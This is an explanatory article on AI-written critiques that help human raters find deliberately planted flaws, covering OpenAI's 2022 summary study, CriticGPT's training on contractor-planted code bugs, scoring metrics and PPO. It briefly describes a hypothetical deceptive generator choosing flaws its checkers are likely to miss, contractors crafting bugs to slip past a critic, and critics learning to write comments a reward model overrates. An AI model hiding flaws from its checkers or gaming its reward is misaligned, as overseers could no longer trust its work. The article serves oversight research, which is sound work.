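# AI-written critiques as aids for humans finding deliberately planted flaws

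## Why experimenters plant flaws

A planted-flaw experiment measures how well people or AI systems find mistakes. The experimenter deliberately puts an error into a piece of work, such as a summary or a computer program, and records what it is. Someone else then checks the work without seeing that record. In some experiments the checkers also get a critique, which is one or more comments written by an AI model that point to specific flaws. If people with critiques find the planted error more often than people without them, the critiques helped. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, ran a test like this on summaries in 2022, and in 2024 it used planted bugs to train a code-reviewing model called CriticGPT. By 2026 researchers were also planting errors in psychology papers, astrophysics preprints and research proposals, mostly to test AI reviewers working alone.

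The generator is the AI system or person whose answer someone is checking. The critic is an AI model that reads a question and an answer and writes what is wrong with the answer. A rater is a person paid to judge answers or write critiques of them.

### What raters miss

Interest in critiques comes from the way companies train language models. In training from human feedback, people compare several answers from a model and mark which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences, and the company then adjusts the first model so that its answers get higher scores from the second. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also describes newer methods that skip the reward model but still start from human preferences.

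An answer with an error that the rater overlooks therefore earns as much reward as a correct one, and perhaps more if it reads better. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) points out that few people could find all the bugs in a large program or all the false statements in a long essay, so a model may learn to produce answers that look good but contain the sort of errors people miss.

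People miss many errors. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had 475 online workers judge whether single sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model, were accurate. The workers could search the web, and on average they were right 75.1% of the time. Experts also miss errors in long technical texts. *Keep calm and carry on*, a critical account of academic peer review, recounts an experiment in which reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* read papers with nine major errors planted in each. The average reviewer found about three. *The Peer Review Process* describes a 1998 study by Godlee, Gale and Martyn in which no reviewer found more than five of the eight errors planted in a paper.

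Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of how people can give a model good feedback on tasks they find hard to evaluate. Most proposals use AI systems to help people evaluate the model's answers. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind prefer the term "amplified oversight", because "scalable" can also mean judging a very large number of answers, which is a different problem.

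Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) argue in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that critiques help because confirming a bug is easier than finding it. In an example from *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, by McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), a user asks for a program that opens files only if they are inside a folder called /safedir. ChatGPT's program checks whether the file's location begins with "/safedir", and a rater skimming the code could easily accept that check. CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name would pass it. The rater can then confirm the bug in a few seconds by thinking of a file in /safedir-old, which the program would open because its location also begins with "/safedir".

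This advantage has limits. Saunders and colleagues note that a critique of an answer about how to solve climate change may depend on an economic forecast that is also hard to judge. Even a critique of code can make an obscure claim about an unfamiliar library, and the rater must then check that claim as well as the code.

### Why counting reports is not enough

Suppose one rater, working alone, reports two flaws in an answer, and another, who has seen a critic's comments, reports four. The extra two may be errors that the first rater overlooked or bad comments that the second rater accepted because they sounded right, and the count would be the same in both cases. Saunders and colleagues objected to their own results on these grounds, noting that more reported flaws did not show that the raters had become better at finding flaws.

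Jain and colleagues found evidence of this danger. They built an AI fact-checker and selected the 280 sentences on which its confidence was low. Where the fact-checker was right, raters who saw its reasoning and verdicts judged 86% of the sentences correctly, compared with 71% for raters without help. Where it was wrong, raters with the same help did significantly worse than those without it, although they saw a warning that the verdict could be incorrect. Overall, the help did not significantly improve accuracy. An experimenter who looked only at the sentences where the fact-checker was right would have concluded that the help worked.

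Another person could judge each reported flaw, but that person would have much the same blind spots as the rater. Raters in the 2022 study agreed only about 75% of the time on which of two critiques was more helpful. Specialists are slow and expensive, and they also disagree. In one part of *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a collection of answers with expert notes on their errors, pairs of clinicians worked through 319 medical exam questions chosen because they were hard for an AI model. They spent a median of 29 minutes on each question. On 97 of the questions, neither clinician reached the official answer, and the researchers could not tell whether the clinicians or the answer key was wrong.

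Another option is to collect answers in which somebody has already found an error. McAleese and colleagues did this as well, but such a collection is biased towards errors that people can spot.

Planting a flaw avoids much of the difficulty because the planter knows the answer in advance. The planter writes a reference description of the flaw, and the experimenter compares each rater's report with it. If assisted raters describe the planted flaw more often than unassisted raters, gullibility is a poor explanation, because accepting false comments would not help them describe a real error.

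The description also exposes judgements that are right for the wrong reason. Recchia and colleagues note that most earlier research on oversight asked only whether a judge correctly rejected a bad answer, which a judge can do while objecting to something harmless. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, used reference descriptions to check for this. They showed AI models two versions of a machine-learning experiment, one with a planted flaw, and asked which was sounder. Models often answered correctly when the versions came in one order and incorrectly when they came in the other, which looks like guessing. The researchers then had another model compare the reasons given for the correct answers with the description of the flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 had identified the flaw in 92% of those answers, and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 in 76%. Most of the answers that looked like guesses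 were therefore not guesses, which the choices alone could not have shown.

McAleese and colleagues also planted flaws for more mundane reasons. Many ordinary answers contain no severe error, so comparing critiques of them produces little useful data. Without a known bug, raters may also prefer a critique for its style and fail to notice that it leaves out an important problem. Raters agreed more when they had a reference description of the bug.

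However, the answer key can be wrong. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports a manual audit of 40 errors planted in scientific papers. The audit found that 33 were valid, 2 were not errors and 5 were ambiguous. Ebadian and colleagues estimate from a human check that 86% of their items are valid. A reviewer who rightly ignores an invalid "flaw" loses marks, so a small difference between two scores may come from mistakes in the key.

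### Scoring a critic

In a hypothetical test, a critic reads ten programs, each with one planted bug, and makes 20 comments. Seven comments each identify a different planted bug. Five describe real but minor problems, such as a confusing variable name. Eight describe problems that do not exist.

| Measure | What it counts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate (also called recall) | Share of the known flaws that the critic points out | 7 of 10, or 70% |
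| Precision | Share of the comments that point to real problems | 12 of 20, or 60% |
| False alarms | Comments describing a problem that does not exist | 8 of 20, or 40% |
| Nitpicks | Comments that are true but too minor to matter | 5 of 20, or 25% |

Catch rate and precision have different denominators, and it is easy to raise one while lowering the other. A critic that flagged every line of every program would catch all ten bugs but be useless. Real systems show a milder form of this. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran several AI reviewers on them. The reviewer with the highest catch rate, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors and made 512 comments, while the one with the lowest caught 30 and made 125.

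The results also depend on which definitions the experimenter chooses. An experimenter who gives no credit for nitpicks would put the precision in the example at 7 of 20, or 35%. McAleese and colleagues measured whether a whole critique contained at least one false alarm, which depends on how the false comments are distributed. The eight false comments in the example would affect 80% of the critiques if each fell on a different program, but only 20% if they all fell on two programs.

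The critic's catch rate is also not the same as that of the person using it. If the critic catches seven of ten bugs, a rater might dismiss two of its seven correct comments and find one of the three remaining bugs alone, for a total of six. The rater might also believe three of the false alarms. The rater's final judgement is what matters for training a model, so an experiment on a critic alone answers only part of the question.

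Experimenters need to plant flaws to measure the catch rate, but not to measure precision. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, measured both for an AI checker of published AI papers. To measure precision, people examined 316 mistakes that the checker had flagged in unaltered papers and confirmed 263 of them, or 83.2%. This method can't measure the catch rate because nobody has a full list of the mistakes in a published paper, so nobody knows what the checker missed. To measure the catch rate, the researchers put 90 mistakes into copies of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them.

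Planted flaws alone reveal little about false alarms. Litvak did not establish how many of those 512 comments were correct, since a comment that matches no planted error may still describe a real weakness of the original paper. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) addressed this by also giving each reviewer a copy of every paper with nothing planted in it. These copies can still contain the papers' original mistakes, so a panel of AI models and some automatic calculations sorted the complaints into real issues, false alarms and unclear cases. Most of the systems had false-alarm rates below 10%.

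### Planted, accidental and chosen flaws

Experimenters study planted flaws mainly to learn about other kinds of flaws. Developers want critics that catch accidental flaws, the errors that a person or model makes without intending to. Safety researchers also worry about chosen flaws, the errors that a deceptive generator (an AI system trying to get bad work past its checkers) selects because it expects the checkers to miss them.

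A contractor could have planted the faulty folder check in a correct program, a model could have written it by mistake, or a deceptive model could have written it to leave a way in. The program's text would be identical in each case, so a critic that caught the flaw in one case would presumably catch it in the others. But the flaw's origin affects which other flaws are likely to appear with it. A catch rate is an average over a particular collection of flaws, and it applies to another collection only if the two are alike in the ways that affect how easily the checker catches flaws.

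In the 1970s, software engineers added known bugs to programs to estimate how many real ones were left. If testers found 7 of 10 planted bugs and also 14 real ones, the engineers assumed that 14 was likewise 70% of the total, so the program had 20 real bugs and 6 remained. This estimate is accurate only if real bugs are as easy to find as planted ones. If real bugs are harder to find, more than 6 remain.

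The same critic can have very different catch rates on planted, accidental and deceptive flaws. Suppose a critic catches 90% of wrong calculations but only 20% of missing safety checks. Experimenters who plant eight wrong calculations for every two missing checks will measure a catch rate of 76%. If accidental flaws are split evenly between the two types, the critic will catch 55% of them. If a deceptive generator exploits the critic's weakness by only leaving out safety checks, the critic will catch 20%. Such a weakness is plausible, since Litvak found seven planted errors that no AI reviewer caught, and in all seven the planter had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake.

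Critics might also do better on ordinary slips than on planted flaws, because experimenters often try to plant subtle errors. All these experiments leave open the empirical question of whether success at catching planted flaws predicts success at catching accidental and chosen ones.

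## The 2022 experiment with misleading summaries

Saunders and colleagues tested critiques on both accidental and planted flaws. Their raters looked for problems in summaries written by a language model, by people doing their best, and by people trying to mislead the reader. Each misleading summary contained a planted flaw, while any flaws in the other summaries were accidental.

Each summary covered one aspect of a passage, such as a character's personality in a short story or the duties of a government department. The passages also included Wikipedia articles and web pages, mostly news. Contractors hired by OpenAI wrote the questions and had to choose topics that a reader could not cover by searching for a keyword. They usually included one topic that the passage did not mention, for which the right response was "No answer".

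The critic was a model of the same type as GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT. It learned by imitating contractors, who had written about 15,000 critiques of topic summaries and demonstrated several related tasks. The same model also wrote the model summaries in the experiment. The critiques in its training data mostly concerned flaws in model-written summaries, so any help it gave with the misleading summaries came largely from training on accidental flaws.

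### Writing summaries that mislead

For each question, one contractor wrote both an honest summary and a misleading one. The misleading summary had to be clearly wrong, but in a way that would take readers a long time to notice. The researchers asked for severe flaws of different kinds. For an accuracy flaw, the summary might contradict a hard-to-find part of the passage or something the passage only implied. For a coverage flaw, it might leave out an important detail that was easy to overlook.

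The writer then recorded an "intended critique", which served as the reference description of the flaw. Each summary usually had only one, because several obvious faults would make it easy to recognize as misleading.

Saunders and colleagues published ten cases from the experiment. The table shows four of them.

| Topic of the summary | Planted flaw | Rater without critiques | Rater with critiques |
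|---|---|---|---|
| What happened to Yafa in the winter of 1990 | Soldiers came for her mother (in the passage, they came for her father) | Found it | Found it |
| Duties of Azerbaijan's interior ministry | The ministry prevents crimes by judges | Reported missing duties instead | Found it |
| Andrew Birkin's character | He was reckless before he moved into a silver bus | Reported only that some details were wrong | Found it |
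| Responsibilities of the Isle of Man Treasury | The summary omits that there are almost 50 of them | Objected to a detail about staff numbers | Objected to details about the customs division |

The researchers drew the ten cases at random from those in which raters had used at least one model critique on each of the three summaries. The cases illustrate the procedure, but they can't show how often the critiques helped.

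These ten cases do show how much the planted flaws varied. The writers rated nine of the flaws "major" or "critical", the top two of four levels, and the one in the summary about Azerbaijan "minor". Two of the ten misleading summaries consisted only of "No answer", although the passage did discuss the topic, so a rater could refute them by finding a single relevant sentence. The Treasury summary was harder to fault because everything left in it was true. Litvak's AI reviewers had similar trouble with deletions, although in another of these ten cases a critique did lead the rater to a missing detail.

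### How the raters worked

Six raters worked on each question, and none had seen the passage before. Two read the model's summary, two read the honest one and two read the misleading one. In each pair, only one rater saw critiques.

They were asked to write as many different criticisms of the summary as they could. They gave each criticism a severity and a category, and they rated the whole summary from 1 to 7. They had no time limit but were instructed to read only as much of the passage as they needed.

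The assisted raters saw up to eight critiques of each summary. The critic wrote eight, with different amounts of randomness to vary them, and the software removed duplicates. Each critique had a helpfulness score beside it, the model's estimate of the probability that a person would judge the critique valid and helpful. The critiques with the highest scores came first.

Raters could adopt a critique by clicking a button that copied it into their own list, and they could then edit it. They edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted. In the Treasury case, the rater adopted a critique with a score of 0.04, so raters did not simply follow the scores. But a bad critique could be easier to accept than to refute, because refuting it could mean searching a long passage.

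### More flaws, and more of the right ones

Raters with critiques reported about 50% more flaws than raters without them. On the model's summaries, they reported at least one flaw 78% of the time, compared with 54% for unassisted raters, and gave an average rating of 4.9, compared with 5.6.

Some of the extra reports were correct. One honest summary described a man looking for his coworker at "the court". The unassisted rater gave it 7 out of 7. The assisted rater gave it 5 after adopting a critique that the two men worked at a golf course. Without reference descriptions, though, the researchers could not tell how many of the other extra reports were correct.

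The person who had written each misleading summary read the raters' criticisms, decided whether any of them covered the planted flaw, and judged whether each criticism was valid.

| Misleading summaries | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who found the planted flaw | 27% ± 5 | 45% ± 5 |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.09 |
| Share of criticisms judged valid | 73% | 71% |

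The ± figures are standard errors, which estimate how much a result would vary by chance if the researchers repeated the experiment. The catch rate rose by 18 percentage points. If the errors in the two groups are independent, the standard error of that difference is the square root of 5² + 5², or about 7 points, so the difference is about 2.5 standard errors from zero. If critiques had no effect, a difference this large would appear about 1% of the time.

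The size of the improvement is much less certain than its existence. A 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 4 to 32 points. The standard errors of 5 points suggest that the experiment used only about 80 to 100 misleading summaries. According to the paper's introduction, raters found the planted flaw 50% more often. Going from 27% to 45% is a relative increase of 67%, so the 50% figure is a cautious rounding, but increases of 10% or 150% would also be compatible with the data.

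Even with critiques, raters missed 55% of the planted flaws, so a model trained on their judgements would still often go unpenalized for such errors.

The share of valid criticisms barely changed, which suggests that the critiques did not make raters much more gullible. However, assisted raters made more criticisms, so they also made more invalid ones. If unassisted raters made 0.62 valid criticisms per summary and 73% of their criticisms were valid, they also made about 0.23 invalid ones per summary, compared with about 0.39 for assisted raters by the same calculation. A developer using the assisted raters' criticisms to train a model would get more valid criticisms of each summary, but also more invalid ones.

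These figures depend on the writers' judgement. A writer knew what the planted flaw was, but still had to decide whether a criticism that only came close to it counted. In one summary of what an article described as forbidden, the writer had left out two things central to the story, a convert's trousers and uncovered hair. The assisted rater's criticism mentioned both, but presented them as a correction to a different sentence, so a strict judge might not have counted it.

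### Which flaws, and how long it took

Most of the additional flaws were minor, and most were omissions. Major and critical flaws also increased, as did inaccuracies, but by less. Omissions are easy for a critic to find because a short summary must leave things out. For example, one rater gave the model's summary of the Treasury's duties 7 out of 7, while the assisted rater took off two points because the summary did not mention that the Treasury was the government's finance department. Comments like this inflate the count of flaws but not the share of planted flaws that raters catch.

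The critiques hardly changed how long raters took. In an earlier trial, the researchers compared raters who saw no critiques, four critiques or eight.

| Critiques shown | Minutes per summary | Flaws reported per summary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.27 ± 0.31 | 0.74 ± 0.05 |
| Four | 5.82 ± 0.27 | 1.06 ± 0.07 |
| Eight | 6.26 ± 0.27 | 1.31 ± 0.08 |

Raters who saw eight critiques reported 77% more flaws than unassisted raters in the same time. Seeing four critiques may have saved raters a little time, but the difference is small enough to be chance. Highlighting quotations that supported each critique saved raters a little under a minute but did not help them find more flaws. Highlighting words that the critique shared with the passage saved almost as much time.

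Before asking people to find flaws, the researchers tested whether critiques helped raters choose between answers, as in ordinary training from human feedback. They treated the combined judgement of five unassisted raters as the correct choice. Critiques written by people made a single rater significantly more accurate. Critiques written by the model produced a small improvement that could have been chance. The researchers dropped this design because detecting an effect required too much labelling.

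The main experiment shows that raters found more flaws with critiques, which is only one step towards better training. The lower ratings suggest that the critiques also changed raters' overall opinions of the summaries. But a rating can fall because of a serious error or several nitpicks, and the experiment did not test whether a model trained on assisted judgements would write better summaries.

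### Larger models as critics of their own work

A critic can only help people supervise a model if it improves as the model does. Better models make fewer mistakes, and the remaining ones may be harder to see. It isn't obvious that a model should be able to find its own errors, since a model that could recognise an error might have avoided it. The counterargument is that recognising an error is often easier than avoiding one.

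Saunders and colleagues studied this with five models of different capability. Fewer than 15% of the weakest models' summaries left raters with nothing to criticise, compared with more than 30% of the best models' summaries. The researchers had each model criticise summaries from all five, and raters judged whether the critiques were helpful. Better models wrote more helpful critiques. Their summaries were also harder to criticise, even among those in which a rater had found a flaw.

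These two trends have opposite effects on how often a model can critique its own summaries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model writes a helpful critique for 40% of its own flawed summaries and 25% of a large model's, while the large model does so for 70% of the small model's and 55% of its own. The large model's summaries are harder for both models to critique, but the rate of successful self-critique still rises from 40% to 55%. The researchers found this pattern, with critiquing ability improving faster than the summaries became harder to criticise.

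Saunders and colleagues were cautious about how far the trend would extend. The training data contained more critiques of summaries from the more capable models, which could have favoured those models, although the researchers thought this effect was small. They also tested artificial tasks in which a program could check every critique, such as adding six-digit numbers and sorting words alphabetically. The results were broadly similar but less consistent. The researchers concluded that they had no strong reason to think the trend was fundamental.

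Later studies also found that larger models make better critics. In *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers trained critics of three sizes from the same model family, Qwen2.5. Their scores for identifying errors, on a measure that combines catch rate and precision, were 12.5% with 1.5 billion parameters, 29.9% with 7 billion and 45.1% with 72 billion. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model.)

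*DeepCritic* (2025) also found that larger models were better critics, but that training had a large effect at a fixed size. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 34.1 before any training as a critic and 54.1 after training on about 4,500 detailed critiques. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs instead of giving it examples to copy, then raised the score to 63.5. With more and better data for that stage, the small model scored higher overall than GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's main models of 2024.

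The evidence on self-critique is weaker. *RealCritic* (2025) compared models' direct solutions with their results after criticising their own work. The average change ranged from a loss of 5.1% to a gain of 3.3%, depending on the model. The largest gain came from o1-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. It improved by 24% on one set of college mathematics problems, but like the other models it did worse after self-critique on GPQA and MMLU-STEM, two tests of specialist knowledge. The models dated from around 2024, and the contrast between o1-mini and the rest suggests that how well self-critique worked depended heavily on how a model was trained.

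*RealCritic* tests a model working alone, which can follow a mistaken critique and change a correct answer to a wrong one. In the 2022 experiment, a person read the critiques and could ignore the bad ones, so a critic could be useful even if many of its comments were wrong.

Saunders and colleagues also had models revise their own summaries without human involvement. Only the larger models improved their summaries. Revising in response to a critique seemed to work better than revising without one, but only when the researchers generated several critiques and used the one with the highest helpfulness score. Generating several revisions without critiques and choosing the best appeared to work at least as well. The paper's main evidence for critiques is therefore the help they gave people.

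### An easy task

People don't find it hard to summarise part of a short text or to check the result. OpenAI acknowledged that its models were no more capable than the raters at this task, and raters judged the best model's critiques substantially less helpful than those written by people. It may therefore seem odd that the model's critiques helped, or that unassisted raters missed 73% of the planted flaws.

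Reading time probably explains much of this. The passages were about 1,500 to 2,900 words long and would take 6 to 12 minutes to read in full at 240 words a minute. Raters spent at most about ten minutes on the whole task. Following their instructions, many probably never read the sentence that contradicted the summary. The critic processed the whole passage every time. A critique saying that Yafa's father was taken, not her mother, gave the rater a specific fact to look for, which they could confirm by finding the right sentence.

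If this explanation is right, the experiment shows that critiques can direct people's attention to errors they can already understand. It provides little evidence about errors that a rater could not recognise even after reading everything. Saunders and colleagues warned that their results might not carry over to harder tasks, where people most need help.

The summaries also lacked any firm standard of correctness. For example, people can reasonably disagree about whether a summary should mention the names of someone's children. Except for the planted flaws, which were known in advance, the researchers depended on the opinions of contractors, who made mistakes themselves. The researchers suggested moving to subjects with more objective answers, including programming and mathematics.

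The critic's training was another limitation, because a model that only imitated people was unlikely to write a critique that none of the contractors would have written. The contractors who taught it also came from the same pool as the raters, and the researchers described the experiment as using models to make those raters more careful. Reinforcement learning might produce a critic that finds errors the contractors would miss, but it might also produce a generator whose errors are harder to find. The researchers did not know whether self-critique would still improve with scale if the critic and generator were both trained this way. The models could also detect some flaws that they failed to explain in a critique.

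Two years later, McAleese and colleagues addressed some of these limitations by training a critic with reinforcement learning and testing it on code from real users' requests.

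## How CriticGPT was trained on planted bugs

McAleese and colleagues made CriticGPT from a version of GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. CriticGPT writes a critique as a series of comments, each attached to a quotation from the program.

In the file-path example, CriticGPT quoted the line that uses Python's `startswith` function to check whether a file's location begins with "/safedir". It flagged the check as insecure because a user could bypass it with a similarly named folder or with a symlink, a file that points to another location. It recommended `os.path.commonpath` instead. That function compares whole folder names, so it would block a path into /safedir-old, but it doesn't follow symlinks, so it wouldn't block those. CriticGPT also criticized the program for opening files only for reading, although the user hadn't mentioned writing to them, and for error messages that could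 reveal internal details. McAleese and colleagues acknowledged that these other comments overstated the problems.

The `startswith` bug was ChatGPT's own mistake, made while answering a question that the researchers took from an earlier study of code security. But CriticGPT had learned to write comments about bugs largely from programs that contractors had broken on purpose.

### Planting a bug

The researchers started with requests and answers from the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They kept answers in which at least half the lines were Python, took the largest block of code from each and threw away the surrounding explanation. The programs that contractors later altered averaged about 400 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is a few dozen lines.

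A contractor then edited the program to introduce a subtle bug, a step the researchers called tampering. In the paper's example, a function should make n separate lists, and the original code builds each one individually. The altered code, `[[]] * n`, looks like a neater way to write the same thing, but it creates n references to a single list, so anything the user adds to one list appears in all of them. A quick test might not expose the bug, because the function still returns what look like n empty lists.

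Next, the contractor wrote a reference description, explaining the bug as if they had just caught it in a code review.

Before submitting the bug, the contractor ran a critic on the altered program to confirm that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. If the critic caught the bug all three times, the researchers asked the contractor to try something trickier. They called this adversarial collection because the contractor was trying to get a bug past the critic.

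The rule was lenient, and the researchers did not enforce it strictly. If the three attempts are independent, a bug that the critic catches 90% of the time still has a 27% chance of passing (1 − 0.9³), and one that it catches half the time has an 87.5% chance. The rule therefore screened out mainly bugs that the critic found almost every time. The researchers still found that it made the bugs noticeably harder to spot, both for the critics and for themselves.

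The rule would eventually become too easy to satisfy if the opponent never improved. The researchers updated the critic twice during the months of data collection, so contractors wrote many of the bugs to get past ChatGPT and many others to get past an early CriticGPT. *Hide and Seek with LLMs* (2025) gives some separate evidence that an opponent matters. In its experiments, models were trained to write wrong answers to mathematics problems, and the errors from a model trained without an opponent were the easiest for other models to correct.

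If the contractors' edits had a recognisable style, a critic could learn to spot the edits without understanding the bugs. To check for this, McAleese and colleagues trained other models to predict whether someone had tampered with a program. Small models did poorly, so the edits had no trivial giveaway. Larger models did better, but this could simply be because they understood the code better.

The researchers looked at the 10% of cases in which the largest classifier was most confidently wrong. Critics found the planted bug in about 54% of them, which suggests that they were not relying on the same clues as the classifier. The critics explained many bugs that the classifier had failed to detect, whereas in the 2022 work on summaries, models had sometimes detected flaws that they failed to explain.

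### Ranking four critiques

The contractor who had planted the bug then compared four critiques of the altered program. Models had written three of them, and the fourth came from the contractor's own description. The contractor rated each critique on a scale from 1 to 7 for whether it pointed out the planted bug, whether it missed any other severe problem, whether it contained a nitpick or a false alarm, and how concise it was. The contractor also rated each critique's overall quality compared with the other three, and the training used the ranking from these overall ratings.

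According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the same person planted the bug and rated the critiques because someone who has just planted a bug can easily tell whether a critique has caught it. However, contractors tended to rate their own bug descriptions more highly than independent raters did, although they occasionally preferred a model's critique. This bias may have made CriticGPT's critiques shorter, since the contractors' descriptions averaged 126 tokens and the models' critiques of the same programs averaged 310.

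Including the description also ensured that every comparison contained at least one critique that caught the bug. Because contractors had looked for bugs that the critic sometimes missed, at least one of the models' critiques had a good chance of missing it. If all four critiques had caught it, the ranking would have depended much more on style.

The paper's figures for total and average length imply that there were about 7,300 programs altered by contractors, with three model-written critiques each, and about 5,700 unaltered programs, with four critiques each and no reference description. By this count, 56% of the programs contained a planted bug, a smaller share than the "large majority" of the training data that the paper describes.

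### From rankings to a reward

During reinforcement learning, the model writes far more critiques than contractors could rank, and each one needs a score. McAleese and colleagues therefore trained a reward model to predict the contractors' rankings. It takes the request, the program and a critique, and outputs a single number.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual way to train such a model. If critiques A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a rater will prefer A is

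P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If critique A scores 2 and critique B scores 1, the predicted probability that the contractor preferred A is 73%. Training increases the gap between the scores if the contractor did prefer A, and reduces or reverses it if the contractor preferred B. A ranking of four critiques without ties contains six such pairs.

The reference description helped contractors produce better rankings, but it would not be available when CriticGPT reviewed a new program. The reward model therefore had to judge from the program itself whether a comment was right, which required some ability to detect bugs. When it judged wrongly, CriticGPT could learn the same mistakes. The researchers trained the reward model on all their critique comparisons and as much of ChatGPT's ordinary preference data as their compute budget allowed.

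### Adjusting the critic in small steps

The researchers then trained the critic with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), where the "policy" is the model being trained. The critic writes a critique of a program from the training data, and the reward model scores it. A value function predicts the score, and the advantage is the actual score minus the predicted score. If the predicted score was 1.0 and the critique received 1.5, the advantage is +0.5, and PPO makes the critic more likely to write those words in that situation. If the advantage is negative, PPO makes the critic less likely to write them.

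PPO also limits how much the critic can gain from each change. Let ρ be the probability of a word under the updated critic divided by its probability under the critic that wrote the critique, and let A be the advantage. PPO tries to increase the smaller of two quantities:

ρ × A and clip(ρ) × A,

where clip(ρ) is ρ itself, except that it can't go below a floor or above a ceiling, such as 0.8 and 1.2.

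Suppose the old critic had a 10% chance of writing a certain word, and the advantage A is +0.5. Raising that chance to 12% makes ρ equal to 1.2 and ρ × A equal to 0.6. Raising it to 15% makes ρ × A equal to 0.75, but the clipped quantity is still 0.6, so the further increase gains nothing. PPO then stops raising the word's probability until the critic has written new critiques and the reward model has scored them. When the advantage is negative, PPO stops lowering the probability once it falls below 8%.

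PPO limits each update because the scores apply to critiques that the old critic wrote, and are a poor guide to a critic that behaves very differently. OpenAI's tutorial *Proximal Policy Optimization* describes the aim as taking the largest improvement step that does not risk a collapse in performance. It also warns that the updated model can still move too far despite the clipping, so the tutorial's version of PPO stops an update early when that happens.

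Many small training steps can still add up to a large change. The critic might gradually learn to write comments that the reward model overrates, such as confident descriptions of bugs that don't exist. Developers commonly reduce this risk by penalizing a model for drifting from a fixed reference model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula for training from human feedback in which the reward is the reward model's score minus a constant times a measure of this drift.

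McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT similarly to ChatGPT so they could see how much the critique data contributed. Both started from the same partly trained model, but CriticGPT's training used less computing power and consisted only of requests for critiques.

### Training without planted bugs

Collecting critiques of unmodified ChatGPT answers would have been simpler, but McAleese and colleagues were concerned that contractors might be unable to check a critique's obscure claims. This problem, like those of style, overlooked bugs and answers with no severe error, would make the rankings less useful for training the reward model.

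Claims are still hard to check, even with better reviewers. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk on OpenAI's later code reviewer, Trębacz (2025) said that even very experienced engineers found it hard to judge a comment on code they had not written. Trębacz, who had also worked on CriticGPT, had several times dismissed a comment on familiar code, then found after an hour of investigation that the reviewer was right.

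When a bug has been planted, contractors can say definitely whether each critique caught it. An existing collection of known bugs would offer the same advantage, but its code might look quite different from ChatGPT's. Tampering changes only a small part of a program that ChatGPT wrote.

The researchers tested whether the reference description made rankings more consistent by checking how often two contractors preferred the same critique in a pair. The contractors often disagreed about critiques of ordinary low-rated answers, which had no description. They agreed significantly more often when the program had a planted bug and a description. The bugs also differed between the two sets, so the description may not explain the whole improvement. But contractors agreed most on whether a critique had caught the planted bug, and less on whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks, as one would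 expect if the description was helping.

The most direct evidence that planting bugs helped comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to see how much it matters. McAleese and colleagues trained critics only on comparisons from unaltered programs, and these critics did much worse on both planted bugs and bugs that raters had found in ordinary answers. The result on ordinary answers is important because critics trained on planted bugs might do better on other planted bugs just because they are familiar.

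GPT-4 judged the critiques in this ablation, using the same questions as the human raters. The gap was so large that the researchers did not present human evaluations. They suspected that disagreement between contractors had produced a worse reward model. Having less data may also have contributed, since leaving out the altered programs would remove more than half of the collection unless the researchers replaced them. The researchers limited their conclusion to their own computing budget, so a much larger set of ordinary comparisons might have worked.

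The researchers also compared CriticGPT with a version of ChatGPT that had a similar amount of training, but on ordinary ChatGPT data. CriticGPT had higher precision and caught more of the bugs from ordinary answers, even before the researchers added the search procedure described below. This shows that the critique data as a whole was useful, but it doesn't isolate the effect of planting bugs.

Later researchers have found other ways to get a definite answer. *SWE-Critix* (2026) trains models to judge whether an AI coding agent has completed its task. During reinforcement learning, the judge receives a reward of +1 if its yes-or-no verdict matches the result of automatic tests and −1 if it does not. *Critique-Coder* (2025) also bases the reward for a critique on whether its final verdict matches a known label. It replaces PPO with GRPO, a related algorithm that compares several outputs for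 the same prompt and so needs no value function.

These rewards don't require a person to rank anything, so they are much cheaper. But they depend only on the verdict, so a judge that rejects a faulty program for the wrong reason still gets the full reward. A contractor with a reference description of the bug could mark down the same critique for missing it.

McAleese and colleagues suggested that models could also take over planting the bugs. *SPC* (2025) did this for reasoning problems, with a "sneaky generator" that rewrites one step of a correct solution. To confirm that the new step is wrong, another model repeatedly completes the solution from the original step and from the altered one. The researchers keep the pair only if at least 75% of the attempts from the original step succeed and none of those from the altered step do. This check shows that the altered step makes the solution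 fail, but it produces no description of the error.

### Searching for a longer critique

Reinforcement learning made CriticGPT cautious, so it raised fewer false problems than ChatGPT but could also leave out real ones. The researchers added a search procedure, called Force Sampling Beam Search, that runs whenever CriticGPT reviews a program, rather than retraining the model to write more. A beam search extends several partial answers at once and keeps only the most promising.

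The procedure works as follows:

1. The software adds the mark that opens a quotation, which forces the critic to quote part of the program and comment on it. The critic writes four different continuations.
2. The reward model scores the four critiques, and the software keeps the best two.
3. The software removes the ending of each of these two, including the last paragraph if it contains no quotation, and opens a new quotation. The critic writes four continuations of each, making eight new critiques, and the software again keeps the best two.
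4. The software repeats step 3 until there have been four rounds in total.

The first round produces four critiques and each of the other three produces eight, for a total of 4 × [2 × (4 − 1) + 1] = 28. Without the forced quotation, a cautious critic would tend to stop after a comment or two.

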